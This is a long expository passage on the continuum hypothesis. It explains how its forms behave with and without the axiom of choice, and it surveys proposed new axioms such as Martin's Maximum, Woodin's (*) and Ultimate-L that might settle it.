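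With the ω-rule, Robinson arithmetic proves every true arithmetical statement. Even without the rule, it proves each true equation or inequality between particular numbers. A true "there is" statement follows from one of its instances, and a true "for all" statement follows from all its instances by the ω-rule. Repeating these steps gives a proof of any true arithmetical statement. But no person or computer can write out infinitely many premises, so ω-logic is not a practical way to discover these truths.

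ω-logic does not settle CH. A countable transitive model of ZFC and its forcing extensions all have the ordinary whole numbers, so ω-logic allows them all, and CH is true in some and false in others. Koellner also considers β-logic, which additionally requires models to be right about which orderings are well-orderings. Transitive models of ZFC meet this requirement too, so β-logic leaves CH open as well.

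Forcing also cannot change what follows from given axioms in ω-logic. To check whether a statement follows, it is enough to consider countable models, which one can encode as real numbers. Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem therefore covers the question. Forcing can change what follows in full second-order logic, because that logic can express CH by quantifying over sets of real numbers.

The table compares the logics. Here, a logic settles a statement if the statement has the same truth value in every model of the axioms that the logic allows.

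| Logic | Complete proof procedure | Infinite structures that axioms can characterise | Arithmetical statements | CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | Yes | None | Settles only some, if an algorithm can list the axioms | ZFC leaves it open |
| Second-order logic with Henkin semantics | Yes | None | Settles only some, if an algorithm can list the axioms | Second-order ZFC leaves it open |
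| ω-logic | Only with infinitely long proofs | The whole numbers, but not the real line | Settles all | ZFC leaves it open |
| Full second-order logic | No | The whole numbers, the real line and many larger structures | Settles all | The axioms for the real numbers settle it, but no known proof shows which way |

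## Working with or without the axiom of choice

Mathematicians state CH in several ways that are equivalent in ZFC, but the proofs of equivalence use the axiom of choice. The set theorist Asaf Karagila points out in *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a definite problem?* that without choice, even Cantor's own formulations are not equivalent. Anyone asking whether ZF settles CH therefore has to specify which statement they mean.

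### What the axiom adds

The axiom of choice states that for every family of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one element from each. ZF proves this for finite families, and for infinite families when some rule makes the choices, such as taking the least element of each set of natural numbers. The axiom also covers families for which nobody has a rule. The textbook chapter *The Axiom of Choice and Cardinal Arithmetic* contrasts it with axioms such as Pairing and Power Set, because it asserts that a set exists without defining it.

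Over ZF, choice is equivalent to the statement that every set has a well-ordering. *The Axiom of Choice* lists other equivalents, including the statement that of any two sizes, one is less than the other or they are equal. Without choice, two infinite sets can therefore have incomparable sizes.

Giuseppe Vitali used choice in 1905 to construct a set of points that has no length in the sense of Lebesgue measure, the standard extension of length from intervals to more complicated sets. Take a circle of circumference 1, and put two points in the same group when the distance between them along the circle is a rational number. Choice provides a set V with exactly one point from each group. Rotating V by each rational distance below 1 gives countably many copies of V that do not overlap and together cover the circle. If V had length 0, the circle would have length 0, and if V had any positive length,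 the circle would have infinite length.

### Why ZF does not settle choice

Choice holds in Gödel's universe L, so ZF cannot refute it if ZF is consistent. Forcing alone does not give a model in which choice fails, because the forcing extension M[G] satisfies choice whenever M does. Cohen built a smaller model N, which contains M, by keeping only the sets in M[G] that have sufficiently symmetric names. Abraham Fraenkel had used a similar idea in 1922 for a weaker system of set theory.

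Suppose Cohen's finite conditions add a sequence of new real numbers r₀, r₁, r₂, … to M, one for each row of the table that the conditions fill in. Any permutation of the rows maps conditions to conditions and names to names. N contains the value of a name if there is a finite set E of rows such that every permutation that fixes each row in E also fixes the name, and if the names inside it meet the same requirement, each with its own finite set. N satisfies ZF. *Remark 3.4 A Dedekind Finite Borel Set* (Miller, 2015) describes another model of this type, also determined by a group of automorphisms of the conditions.

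The set A = {r₀, r₁, r₂, …} belongs to N, because permuting the rows only lists its elements in a different order. But N contains no infinite list of different elements of A:

1. Suppose f is such a list, and permutations that leave the rows in E alone do not change its name. Since E is finite, f(n) = rᵢ for some n and some i outside E. Some condition p forces this.
2. Choose another row j, outside E, in which p has no entries. Swapping rows i and j turns p into a condition p′ that forces f(n) = rⱼ.
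3. The conditions p and p′ are compatible, because p has no entries in row j and p′ has none in row i. A common extension would force rᵢ = rⱼ, but the new real numbers are all different.

So A is infinite in N but has no countably infinite subset. Every infinite well-ordered set has such a subset, consisting of its first ω elements, so A has no well-ordering in N and choice fails there. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes choice. Adding choice to ZF gives no new arithmetical theorems.

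### Three forms of the continuum hypothesis

Let ω₂ be the first ordinal of size aleph-2. CH has at least three forms:

- The intermediate-set form: no set of real numbers has a size strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the continuum.
- The aleph-1 form: the continuum has size aleph-1.
- The surjection form: no function maps the real numbers onto ω₂.

ZF proves that the aleph-1 form implies the other two. If there are exactly as many real numbers as ordinals below ω₁, then every uncountable set of real numbers has size aleph-1, so none has an intermediate size. It also follows that no function maps the real numbers onto ω₂, because none maps ω₁ onto ω₂.

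The converse needs the axiom of choice, which ensures that the size of the continuum is an aleph. If that aleph is not aleph-1, it is at least aleph-2. Some set of real numbers then has the intermediate size aleph-1, and some function maps the real numbers onto ω₂. So in ZFC, if the aleph-1 form is false, the other two are also false.

This argument fails in ZF, where the continuum may not be an aleph. Cohen's model N contains an intermediate set, made up of A and the real numbers {0}, {1}, {2}, …. It is uncountable because A is. If it were as large as the continuum, it would still be that large after countably many elements were removed, so A would have a countably infinite subset, which it does not.

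The surjection form can nevertheless be true in N. If CH is true in M, it is also true in M[G], because adding countably many Cohen reals does not enlarge the continuum. Any function in N from the real numbers onto ω₂ would belong to M[G], which has the same ω₂ but only aleph-1 real numbers, so no such function exists.

Without the axiom of choice, slightly rewording CH can also change whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version stating that every well-ordering of the real numbers is shorter than ω₂. ZFC proves this version equivalent to the aleph-1 form. In N, however, the real numbers have no well-ordering, so the reworded version is trivially true and the aleph-1 form is false.

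### Solovay's model

The intermediate-set form fails in Cohen's model. In *A Model of Set-Theory in Which Every Set of Reals is Lebesgue Measurable*, Solovay (1970) constructed a model of ZF in which the intermediate-set form is true and the aleph-1 form is false. Every set of real numbers in this model is Lebesgue measurable, and every uncountable one contains a perfect set, which is a non-empty closed set with no isolated points. The model also satisfies dependent choice, an axiom weaker than the axiom of choice that allows a countable sequence of choices, each depending on the ones before.

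A perfect set is as large as the continuum. It contains two separate pieces, each of which contains two more, and so on, so each infinite string of zeros and ones leads to a different point. Hence every uncountable set of real numbers in Solovay's model has the size of the continuum, and the intermediate-set form is true. But the real numbers have no well-ordering there. If they had one, taking the earliest point in each of Vitali's groups would give a set with no measure. The aleph-1 form is therefore false.

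Solovay's construction starts with a countable transitive model M of ZFC that contains an inaccessible cardinal κ. Forcing makes every infinite ordinal below κ countable, so κ becomes the ω₁ of the forcing extension M[G]. Solovay's model consists of the sets in M[G] that are definable from a countable sequence of ordinals and whose elements, elements of elements, and so on are also definable in this way. It has the same real numbers as M[G]. *Vopěnka's Principle without Choice* (2026) shows that Cohen's method of symmetric names also produces this model.

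The proof that an uncountable set B of real numbers in the model contains a perfect set is as follows:

1. Some formula defines B from a countable sequence s of ordinals. The smallest extension of M that contains s, written M[s], has only countably many real numbers from the viewpoint of M[G], because κ is still inaccessible in M[s]. So B has an element x outside M[s].
2. A small part of the forcing adds x to M[s]. The rest of the forcing is symmetric enough that whether x belongs to B depends only on x and s. So some condition p in the small part forces "x is in B and not in M[s]".
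3. Since p does not determine x completely, it has two extensions that disagree about whether some number belongs to x. Each of these has two such extensions in turn, and so on. M[G] can list the dense sets that matter, since there are only countably many, and can meet one more of them at each step.
4. Each infinite path through this tree of conditions gives a generic set containing p, and so an element of B. Different paths give different elements, and together these form a perfect set.

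M[G] satisfies choice and CH. No function in M[G] maps the real numbers onto ω₂, so Solovay's model, which has the same ω₂, contains no such function either. The surjection form of CH is therefore true in Solovay's model.

Solovay also built models of ZFC in which the continuum has size aleph-2, but every uncountable set of real numbers definable from a countable sequence of ordinals contains a perfect set and so has the size of the continuum. In these models, choice implies that some set of real numbers has size aleph-1, but no such set is definable from a countable sequence of ordinals.

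### Why the model needs an inaccessible cardinal

Solovay assumed that ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal has a transitive model, which is more than the independence of CH requires. Some assumption of this strength is needed if dependent choice is to hold. If the intermediate-set form is true and the aleph-1 form is false, then no set of real numbers has size aleph-1, because such a set would either be intermediate, contradicting the first form, or be as large as the continuum, making the second form true.

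For any real number x, let L[x] be the smallest model of ZF that contains x and all the ordinals. Choice holds in L[x], so its real numbers can be well-ordered. They must be countable, or some of them would form a set of size aleph-1. It follows that ω₁ is not the next cardinal after any cardinal λ in L. If it were, some real number x would encode a list of the ordinals below λ, and L[x] would have the same ω₁ as the full universe and therefore uncountably many real numbers. Dependent choice makes ω₁ regular, and GCH holds in L, so ω₁ is an inaccessible cardinal in L.

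Solovay thought that the inaccessible cardinal was probably not needed for a model in which every set of real numbers is merely measurable. Shelah proved in 1984 that it is. *On Regularity Properties of Sets of Reals and Inaccessible Cardinals* presents both directions of the result that ZF with dependent choice and the statement that all sets of real numbers are measurable is consistent exactly when ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal is.

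### The axiom of determinacy

One can also replace choice with an axiom that contradicts it, such as the axiom of determinacy (AD). Müller (2024), in *Independence Phenomena in Mathematics*, describes games in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever. The first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a fixed set; otherwise the second player does. AD states that for every such set, one of the players has a winning strategy, a rule for choosing moves that wins however the opponent plays.

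The axiom of determinacy (AD) implies the intermediate-set form of the continuum hypothesis. The proof uses a game for each set B of infinite strings of zeros and ones. At each turn, the first player chooses a finite string and the second player adds a single digit. The first player wins if the combined infinite string is in B. Whole numbers can encode these moves, so AD applies to the game.

If the first player has a winning strategy, each sequence of digits from the second player leads to a different element of B, and these elements form a perfect set. If the second player has a winning strategy, then for each x in B there is a position consistent with x after which the second player's next reply always differs from x, however far the first player continues along x. Otherwise the first player could produce x and win. That position determines the rest of x, because each later digit of x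 is the opposite of the second player's reply when the first player stops just before it. There are only countably many positions, so B is countable.

According to the textbook chapter *Determinacy*, AD also implies that every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable. Vitali's set then cannot exist, so AD contradicts the axiom of choice and makes the aleph-1 form of the continuum hypothesis false.

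The surjection form is false too. Chan (2019), in *An Introduction to Combinatorics of Determinacy*, explains how real numbers can encode functions from ω₁ to ω₁ under AD. These functions can describe every well-ordering of ω₁, and every ordinal that is at least ω₁ and below ω₂ is the length of one of these well-orderings. So the real numbers map onto ω₂, although no set of real numbers has size aleph-1. Turning this map into a set of aleph-2 real numbers would require picking a real number for each ordinal below ω₂. *Eccentricity, extendable choice and descending distributive forcing* (2025) notes that choice holds for well-orderable families if and only if measuring sets by the ordinals they map onto always agrees with measuring them by the ordinals that fit inside them.

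| Model | No intermediate set | Continuum is aleph-1 | No map onto ω₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | True | True | True |
| Cohen's symmetric model, starting from a model of CH | False | False | True |
| Solovay's model | True | False | True |
| Any model of ZF with AD | True | False | False |
| Any model of ZFC in which CH is false | False | False | False |

So how ZF with AD settles CH depends on the form of CH. The theory proves the intermediate-set form and refutes the other two. Its consistency requires much larger cardinals than Solovay's model does. Set theorists who accept choice usually assume AD only inside L(ℝ), the smallest model of ZF that contains all the real numbers and all the ordinals.

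### Why the generalized continuum hypothesis implies choice

Without the axiom of choice, GCH is usually taken to say that no size lies strictly between that of an infinite set and that of its power set, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Continuum hypothesis*. ZF proves that this statement implies the axiom of choice. Adolf Lindenbaum and Alfred Tarski announced the result in 1926, and Wacław Sierpiński published a proof in 1947.

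Kirst and Rech (2021), in *The Generalised Continuum Hypothesis Implies the Axiom of Choice in Coq*, outline the proof strategy. A set can be well-ordered if a larger one can, so they first enlarge the set to an infinite set Y the same size as two copies of itself. The power set of the original set together with the whole numbers is large enough. P(Y) denotes the power set of Y.

1. Let H be the least ordinal that does not fit inside Y, meaning that no one-to-one function maps it into Y. ZF proves that H exists and that it fits inside P(P(P(Y))), because each smaller ordinal corresponds to a collection of well-orderings of subsets of Y.
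2. Put P(P(Y)) and a separate copy of H together. The combined set is at least as large as P(P(Y)) and at most as large as P(P(P(Y))), so by GCH it has the same size as one of them.
3. If it is as large as P(P(P(Y))), then P(P(P(Y))) fits inside H alone. It therefore has a well-ordering, and so does Y.
4. If it is only as large as P(P(Y)), then H fits inside P(P(Y)), and one can repeat the argument with one power set fewer. After at most three rounds, either Y has a well-ordering or H fits inside Y, which is impossible.

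The third step relies on Cantor's theorem. Let Z be P(P(Y)), and suppose P(Z) fits inside Z and H together. There are as many pairs (a, b) of subsets of Z as there are subsets of Z, so one can assign each pair its own element of Z or H. The pairs assigned elements of Z cannot include every subset a as a first member, because no function maps Z onto P(Z). So for some a, every pair (a, b) is assigned an element of H, and matching each b with that element fits P(Z) inside H.

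Sierpiński's argument applies GCH to three sets, but Ernst Specker later showed that two are enough. Carneiro (2015) checked Specker's version by computer in *GCH implies AC, a Metamath Formalization*. For the whole numbers, Specker's result is that if no size lies between the whole numbers and the continuum, and none between the continuum and its power set, then the continuum has size aleph-1.

In Solovay's model the first of these conditions holds but the conclusion is false, so some size lies between the continuum and its power set. The set of Vitali's groups has such a size. *Perfect set dichotomy theorem in generalized Solovay model* (2025) proves that if the real numbers are divided into groups in this model, either the groups can be well-ordered or some perfect set has all its members in different groups. Vitali's groups have such a perfect set, so there are at least as many groups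 as real numbers.

In Solovay's model, the circle divides into more groups than it has points. Suppose one could label each group with a different real number. For any number c, the points whose labels are below c form a measurable set that rational rotations leave unchanged, and such a set has length 0 or 1. Narrowing down c would then lead to a single label shared by points of total length 1. But only one group has that label, and a group is countable, so its length is 0. The labeling is therefore impossible. There are still fewer groups than sets of points, because the points map onto the groups but not onto all sets of points.

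## Adding axioms that decide the continuum hypothesis

Most set theorists keep the axiom of choice and look for axioms to add to ZFC. Adding CH or its negation would settle the question trivially, so a candidate axiom needs support that does not depend on the answer it gives.

### Reasons for accepting an axiom

In his 1947 essay *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, Gödel argued that CH is either true or false and that the accepted axioms are too weak to decide which. He called for new axioms and described two ways to justify them, which philosophers now call intrinsic and extrinsic.

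An intrinsic justification appeals to the concept of set. On the usual picture, sets form in stages V_α that never end. Gödel thought this picture supports axioms for inaccessible cardinals, which state that the stages continue past a point that the operations of ZFC cannot reach from below.

An extrinsic justification for an axiom appeals to its consequences. Gödel compared axioms justified this way to physical theories, which people accept because they explain a lot and have consequences that can be checked. Donald Martin's work on infinite games is an example. In 1970 he used a measurable cardinal, a kind of large cardinal, to prove that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the winning set is Borel. Five years later he proved the same theorem in ZFC, which confirmed a consequence of the large cardinal axiom without assuming that axiom.

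Gödel expected CH to be false because some of its consequences seemed implausible to him. For example, CH implies that there is a set of points on the line, as large as the continuum, such that every dense open set contains all but countably many of those points. This is weak evidence against CH, since ZFC alone proves that strange sets exist, such as Vitali's non-measurable set.

The philosopher Penelope Maddy later studied how set theorists argue for axioms in practice. In *Naturalism in Mathematics* (1997) she identified two aims of set theory, which are to provide a single theory in which all of mathematics can take place and to allow as many structures as possible to exist. These aims can conflict, because two axioms that each allow many structures may contradict each other.

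### V = L and measurable cardinals

The axiom V = L, which states that every set is constructible, implies choice and GCH. It also settles almost every other question that set theorists have proved independent by forcing. Gödel suggested in 1938 that it might complete the axioms in a natural way, but he later rejected it.

V = L conflicts with measurable cardinals. An uncountable cardinal κ is measurable if one can classify each set of ordinals below κ as large or small so that single points are small and, whenever one splits κ into fewer than κ pieces, exactly one piece is large. In 1961 Dana Scott proved that if V = L, there are no measurable cardinals:

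1. Suppose κ is the least measurable cardinal. Take all functions defined on κ, and count two of them as equal if they agree on a large set. These functions form a copy of a transitive class M. They also yield an elementary embedding j from the universe V into M, which is a map that preserves the truth of every formula. The first ordinal that j moves is κ, so j(κ) is greater than κ.
2. M satisfies ZFC and contains all the ordinals, so it contains all of L. If V = L, then M is the whole universe.
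3. Since j preserves truth, j(κ) is the least measurable cardinal in M, and therefore in V. But κ is the least measurable cardinal in V, and j(κ) is greater than κ.

In *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*, Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024) point out that an embedding of the single stage V_(κ+1) into a transitive set is enough for a contradiction.

Maddy objects to V = L because it restricts which sets exist. Hamkins replies that V = L excludes less than it seems to. If there is a countable transitive model of ZFC with a measurable cardinal, then by Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem there is also one in L. Someone who accepts V = L can therefore still study such models, although they cannot accept that a measurable cardinal exists.

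### Large cardinals and projective determinacy

Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would settle CH. They do settle many questions about definable sets of real numbers. A set of real numbers is projective if it can be defined by a formula that quantifies only over whole numbers and real numbers, and the formula may refer to particular real numbers. Projective determinacy is the axiom of determinacy restricted to games with a projective winning set. Unlike the full axiom, it is compatible with the axiom of choice.

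In the 1980s Martin and John Steel derived projective determinacy from the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals, a kind of large cardinal stronger than measurable cardinals. Projective determinacy implies that every projective set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable and is either countable or contains a perfect set. Under V = L, both properties fail for some projective sets. Measurability fails because V = L implies that there is a projective well-ordering of the real numbers, and hence a projective version of Vitali's set, which is not Lebesgue measurable.

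Settling many questions is therefore not enough to recommend an axiom. Supporters of projective determinacy argue that it extends the regular behaviour ZFC proves for Borel sets to all projective sets. They also point to its connection with large cardinals, a subject that began separately. Woodin showed that projective determinacy in turn implies that for each whole number n there is a transitive model of ZFC with n Woodin cardinals.

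If there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, forcing cannot change the truth of any statement about L(ℝ), which contains all the projective sets. In ZFC alone, Shoenfield's theorem guarantees this only for much simpler statements. The same assumption about Woodin cardinals also implies that no set of real numbers in L(ℝ) has a size strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the continuum.

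This is not evidence for CH. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Martin noticed definable sets could refute CH but never prove it. A definable set of intermediate size would be a counterexample, but a proof that no definable set is a counterexample would not rule out one among the other sets. He also doubted that definable sets are typical, because every uncountable definable set contains a perfect set, while the axiom of choice implies that some uncountable sets do not.

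However, large cardinals do not settle the surjection form of CH. Matthew Foreman and Menachem Magidor hoped to show that large cardinals rule out a map in L(ℝ) from the real numbers onto ω₂. In December 1991 Woodin proved that they do not, because forcing over a universe with large cardinals can produce such a map. Large cardinals do not imply that such a map exists either.

### Why large cardinals leave CH open

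Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that measurable cardinals do not settle CH. They proved that a measurable cardinal κ stays measurable after any forcing with fewer than κ conditions. Cohen's forcing to make CH false uses only aleph-2 conditions, and the forcing to make CH true uses no more conditions than there are real numbers. Both numbers are less than κ because every measurable cardinal is inaccessible, so κ stays measurable after either forcing.

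Suppose the forcing extension M[G] contains a partition of κ into fewer than κ pieces. For each ordinal α below κ, M contains a record of which conditions force α into which piece. There are fewer than κ possible records because κ is inaccessible, so all the ordinals in some set A that is large in M have the same record. Some condition in G forces one element of A into a particular piece, and it forces every other element of A into that piece too, because their records are the same.

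We can define a set in M[G] to be large if it contains a set that is large in M. Exactly one of the pieces is large, since two sets that are large in M always overlap. So κ is measurable in M[G]. Therefore, if ZFC with a measurable cardinal is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes CH.

For larger cardinals, the usual method extends an elementary embedding j instead of a measure. The conditions can be sets that j does not move. The extended embedding sends the value of each name τ to the value of j(τ). *Loose Inductive Set Theories* (2026) uses this method to show that every sufficiently large extendible cardinal stays extendible. A cardinal κ is extendible if, for every α above κ, some elementary embedding from V_α into some V_β moves κ to an ordinal above α and fixes every ordinal below κ.

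Since a small forcing can change CH, an axiom that settles it must do more than add a distant large cardinal.

### Martin's Maximum

In ZFC, for any countable family of dense sets of conditions, there is a set G of conditions that meets every dense set in the family, and any two members of G have a common extension in G. Forcing axioms extend this to families of aleph-1 dense sets. The idea behind them is that the universe already contains many of the objects that forcing could add.

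The axiom cannot cover every forcing. If it applied to the forcing that makes ω₁ countable, meeting aleph-1 dense sets would produce a function from the whole numbers onto ω₁, which is impossible. In 1988 Foreman, Magidor and Saharon Shelah published Martin's Maximum, the widest version that avoids such contradictions. It covers every forcing that preserves the stationary subsets of ω₁. A subset of ω₁ is stationary if it meets every unbounded subset of ω₁ that contains all its own limit points below ω₁. They proved that Martin's Maximum is consistent if ZFC with a supercompact cardinal is. Supercompact cardinals are larger than Woodin cardinals but smaller than extendible ones.

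Martin's Maximum implies that CH is false. Given any list of aleph-1 real numbers, Cohen's finite conditions can be used to describe a new real number. As in Cohen's proof, meeting one dense set for each whole number ensures that the conditions describe a complete real number, and meeting one for each x on the list ensures that this number differs from x. There are aleph-1 of these dense sets in total, so the axiom provides a real number that is not on the list. No list of length aleph-1 therefore contains every real number, so the continuum is at least aleph-2.

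A harder argument uses stationary sets to assign a different ordinal below ω₂ to each real number, so the continuum has size exactly aleph-2.

The support for Martin's Maximum is mostly extrinsic, because the axiom settles many questions about sets of size ℵ₁. Intrinsic support would have to come from the idea that as many sets as possible exist, but this idea does not clearly favour new real numbers over new functions between existing sets. Forcing can also add a function that lists all the real numbers in order type ω₁, and the existence of such a function would make CH true.

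### Axiom (*)

Woodin reached the same size for the continuum by a different method. He found a forcing called ℙmax that can be carried out over L(ℝ). His axiom (*), pronounced "star", is the statement that determinacy holds in L(ℝ) and that the smallest model containing all the ordinals and all the subsets of ω₁ is an extension of L(ℝ) by ℙmax.

Assume that there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal. Then (*) implies that H(ω₂) satisfies every sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" that forcing can make true in it, where any remaining quantifiers range only over members of given sets. The negation of CH has this form: for every function f from ω₁ to the real numbers, there is a real number that is not a value of f. Forcing can make this true, so (*) implies it. A more complicated sentence of the same form implies that there are at most aleph-2 real numbers.

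For many years nobody knew how (*) was related to Martin's Maximum. Models of (*) came from forcing over L(ℝ), where choice fails, while models of Martin's Maximum came from forcing over a universe with choice and a supercompact cardinal. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that (*) follows from Martin's Maximum⁺⁺, a stronger version of Martin's Maximum. It also requires that, given up to aleph-1 names for stationary sets, the set G produces from each name is actually stationary.

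Supporters regard this theorem as extrinsic evidence, because two axioms with different motivations turned out to be closely connected. But both axioms tend to make "for every x there is a y" statements about H(ω₂) true, so they are not two independent reasons to reject CH.

### Freiling's darts

In 1986 Chris Freiling proposed an argument against CH from probability. Suppose CH is true. Arrange the real numbers between 0 and 1 in a well-ordering in which each has only countably many predecessors, and let f(x) be the countable set consisting of x and its predecessors. Two people throw darts at this interval, and the darts land on x and y. Because f(x) is countable, the second dart has probability 0 of hitting it. By symmetry, the first dart has probability 0 of hitting f(y). We should therefore expect neither dart to hit the other's set. But at least one always does, because either x and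 y are equal or one comes before the other in the well-ordering.

The argument treats the set S of pairs (x, y) with y in f(x) as though it had a probability. Each vertical line in the unit square meets S in a countable set, while each horizontal line meets it in all but countably many points. If S had an area, adding up the vertical lines would give 0 and adding up the horizontal lines would give 1. So S is not measurable, and one cannot infer from an event's having probability 0 for each fixed x that it has probability 0 overall.

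Mumford and Friedman (2026), in *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician*, defend Freiling's intuition by imagining throwers so far apart that no light signal could pass between them before they throw. Then neither dart comes first, and neither thrower can know where the other's dart has landed. This supports the independence of the throws but gives no reason to think that every set of pairs has a probability.

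Freiling's principle states that for every function f assigning a countable set of real numbers to each real number, there are x and y such that neither is in the other's set. In ZFC this is equivalent to the negation of CH. The well-ordering above shows that the principle fails if CH is true. If CH is false, choose aleph-1 real numbers and some y outside all the countable sets that f assigns to them. Since f(y) is countable, at least one of the chosen numbers, x, is not in f(y), and y is not in f(x). The only support for the principle is the intuition about darts.

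The same intuition seems to apply when f assigns sets of length 0 instead of countable sets, but this version contradicts Martin's Maximum. Under Martin's Maximum, every set of aleph-1 real numbers has length 0, and one can well-order the real numbers so that each has at most aleph-1 predecessors. Anyone who rejects CH because of the dart argument therefore has a similar reason to reject Martin's Maximum, one of the main axioms that imply CH is false.

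With infinitely many darts, the intuition contradicts the axiom of choice. Two infinite sequences of real numbers belong to the same group if they differ in only finitely many places, and the axiom of choice lets us select one sequence r from each group. The landing points of all the darts except the i-th determine the group, and therefore r, so we can assign to those darts the countable set of terms of r. The full sequence of landing points agrees with r from some place on, so all but finitely many darts hit the set determined by the others.

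Mumford and Friedman accept the infinite version of the dart argument and replace the axiom of choice with the weaker axiom of dependent choice. Their axioms are true in Solovay's model, where no set of real numbers has a size strictly between that of the natural numbers and that of the reals. Without the full axiom of choice, the dart argument therefore counts against the claim that the continuum has size aleph-1, but not against Cantor's original conjecture that no set of intermediate size exists.

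### Ω-logic and Woodin's argument against CH

Around 2000 Woodin offered a more systematic argument that CH is false, using Ω-logic, which is designed so that forcing does not affect what follows from a theory. A sentence φ is an Ω-consequence of a theory T if, in every forcing extension of the universe, each stage V_α that satisfies T also satisfies φ. If there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, forcing cannot change which sentences are Ω-consequences of T, so Ω-logic is more stable under forcing than full second-order logic.

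With these Woodin cardinals, ZFC settles every statement about L(ℝ) in Ω-logic, but it does not settle CH. Woodin asked which additional axioms would settle every statement about H(ω₂), a structure just large enough to express CH. Assuming the Strong Ω Conjecture, he proved that such axioms exist and that each of them implies in Ω-logic that CH is false.

The Ω Conjecture states that every Ω-valid sentence has a certain kind of infinite proof, given by a well-behaved set of real numbers. A stronger version implies that the Ω-valid sentences are definable in the structure of all sets built from sets no larger than the continuum. If CH were true, this structure would be H(ω₂), and an axiom that settled every statement about H(ω₂) in Ω-logic would make truth in H(ω₂) definable within H(ω₂) itself. Alfred Tarski proved that this is impossible for any structure that can express arithmetic. If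 CH is false, H(ω₂) is smaller than the structure in which the definition works, so this contradiction does not arise.

One difficulty is that many axioms of this kind exist, and they conflict on other statements. Woodin singled out (*) because it makes the most "for every x there is a y" sentences true. Another difficulty is that CH has a similar maximality property. Woodin had proved in 1985 that if there are measurable Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, then CH settles in Ω-logic every statement of the form "there is a set of real numbers such that …" whose remaining quantifiers range only over real numbers.

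CH also makes as many of these statements true as possible. Suppose one of them is true in some forcing extension. A further forcing makes CH true without adding real numbers, so the set that the statement describes still has the required property. Since CH settles the statement in Ω-logic, the statement is true in every forcing extension where CH is true.

So a preference for existence can support either answer, depending on which statements one wants to be true. The case against CH seems more complete because it covers all statements about H(ω₂). However, Woodin also showed that under (*) one can translate the theory of H(ω₂) into that of the much smaller structure H(ω₁), which contains only countable sets built from countable sets. Critics can therefore say that this completeness comes from making H(ω₂) unusually simple.

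### Ultimate-L

Woodin has since turned to an axiom that implies CH. It comes from inner model theory, in which set theorists construct models that resemble L but contain large cardinals. For each model, one can take as an axiom that the universe is that model, and such axioms settle nearly as much as V = L does. But for every model constructed so far, the axiom excludes some stronger large cardinals, so the objection from Scott's theorem applies here too.

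Woodin discovered that this pattern would end with supercompact cardinals. If an inner model inherits a supercompact cardinal from the universe in the expected way, it also inherits all the known larger cardinals that are compatible with choice in the form then under study. An axiom stating that the universe is a model of this kind could then settle CH without excluding those cardinals. Because the approach concerns the whole universe, it also does not require choosing which statements about H(ω₂) to favour.

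The proposed axiom is called V = Ultimate-L. Its exact statement uses HOD, the class of hereditarily ordinal definable sets, which Gödel introduced in 1946. A set is ordinal definable if some formula defines it using finitely many ordinals. It belongs to HOD if it, its elements, their elements and so on are all ordinal definable. HOD satisfies ZFC and contains L. Each definition in L refers only to an earlier stage of L's construction, while a definition in HOD may refer to the whole universe.

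The axiom V = Ultimate-L states that there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal and that any sentence true in some stage V_α is also true in some stage of a model of a certain kind. Each of these models is the HOD of L(A, ℝ), cut off at a certain height, where A is a well-behaved set of real numbers and L(A, ℝ) is the smallest model containing A, all the real numbers and all the ordinals. CH is true in all these models. If CH were false in the universe, the axiom would require it to be false in one of them, so the axiom implies CH.

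Other candidates have similar advantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant based on (*) that would make CH false. Woodin hoped that the theory of the largest known cardinals would help choose between the variants. The main open problem is to prove the Ultimate-L Conjecture, that every universe with an extendible cardinal contains an Ultimate-L with a supercompact cardinal.

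### Exacting cardinals and the HOD Conjecture

Woodin's HOD Dichotomy describes how closely HOD can resemble the universe. If κ is an extendible cardinal, one of two alternatives holds:

- HOD is close to the universe. Every cardinal above κ that is singular, meaning not regular, is also singular in HOD, and HOD has the correct next cardinal after it.
- HOD is far from the universe. Every regular cardinal above κ is a measurable cardinal in HOD.

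There is a similar dichotomy for L, but large cardinals imply that L is far from the universe. Nobody knows whether large cardinals also decide the dichotomy for HOD. The HOD Conjecture states that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves that HOD is close to the universe. A weak form of the Ultimate-L Conjecture implies a weak form of the HOD Conjecture, so refuting this weak HOD Conjecture would also refute the weak Ultimate-L Conjecture.

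Aguilera and colleagues introduced exacting cardinals, which are incompatible with V = HOD. Their definition starts from an axiom that is too strong for ZFC. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved, using choice, that no elementary embedding maps the universe into itself except the one that leaves every set fixed. Exacting cardinals keep part of this idea by shrinking the embedding's domain. A cardinal λ is exacting if, for all ordinals α < λ < ζ, there are a set X and an elementary embedding j from X into V_ζ such that:

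- X contains λ and every element of V_λ, and every formula has the same truth value in X as in V_ζ for elements of X;
- j leaves λ and every ordinal below α fixed, but moves some ordinal below λ.

For ultraexacting cardinals, X must also contain the restriction of j to V_λ.

An exacting cardinal λ is singular because it is the limit of a countable sequence of smaller ordinals. But λ is regular in HOD, which contains no such sequence. If an extendible cardinal lies below λ, HOD cannot be close to the universe. So if ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, the HOD Conjecture is false, as are the weak forms of the HOD and Ultimate-L Conjectures. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) notes that a strongly compact cardinal, which is a weaker assumption, can replace the extendible one.

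No one knows whether the combination is consistent. On their own, exacting cardinals have lower consistency strength than I0, one of the strongest large cardinal axioms that set theorists study alongside choice, and ultraexacting cardinals have the same consistency strength as I0. But the known consistency proofs for the combination with extendible cardinals start from ZF with large cardinals that contradict choice, and set theorists disagree about whether those are consistent. An ultraexacting cardinal below a measurable one implies that ZFC is consistent with I0 embeddings above every ordinal. Adding a much weaker axiom can therefore greatly increase the strength of these cardinals, so it is risky to judge the combination by its parts.

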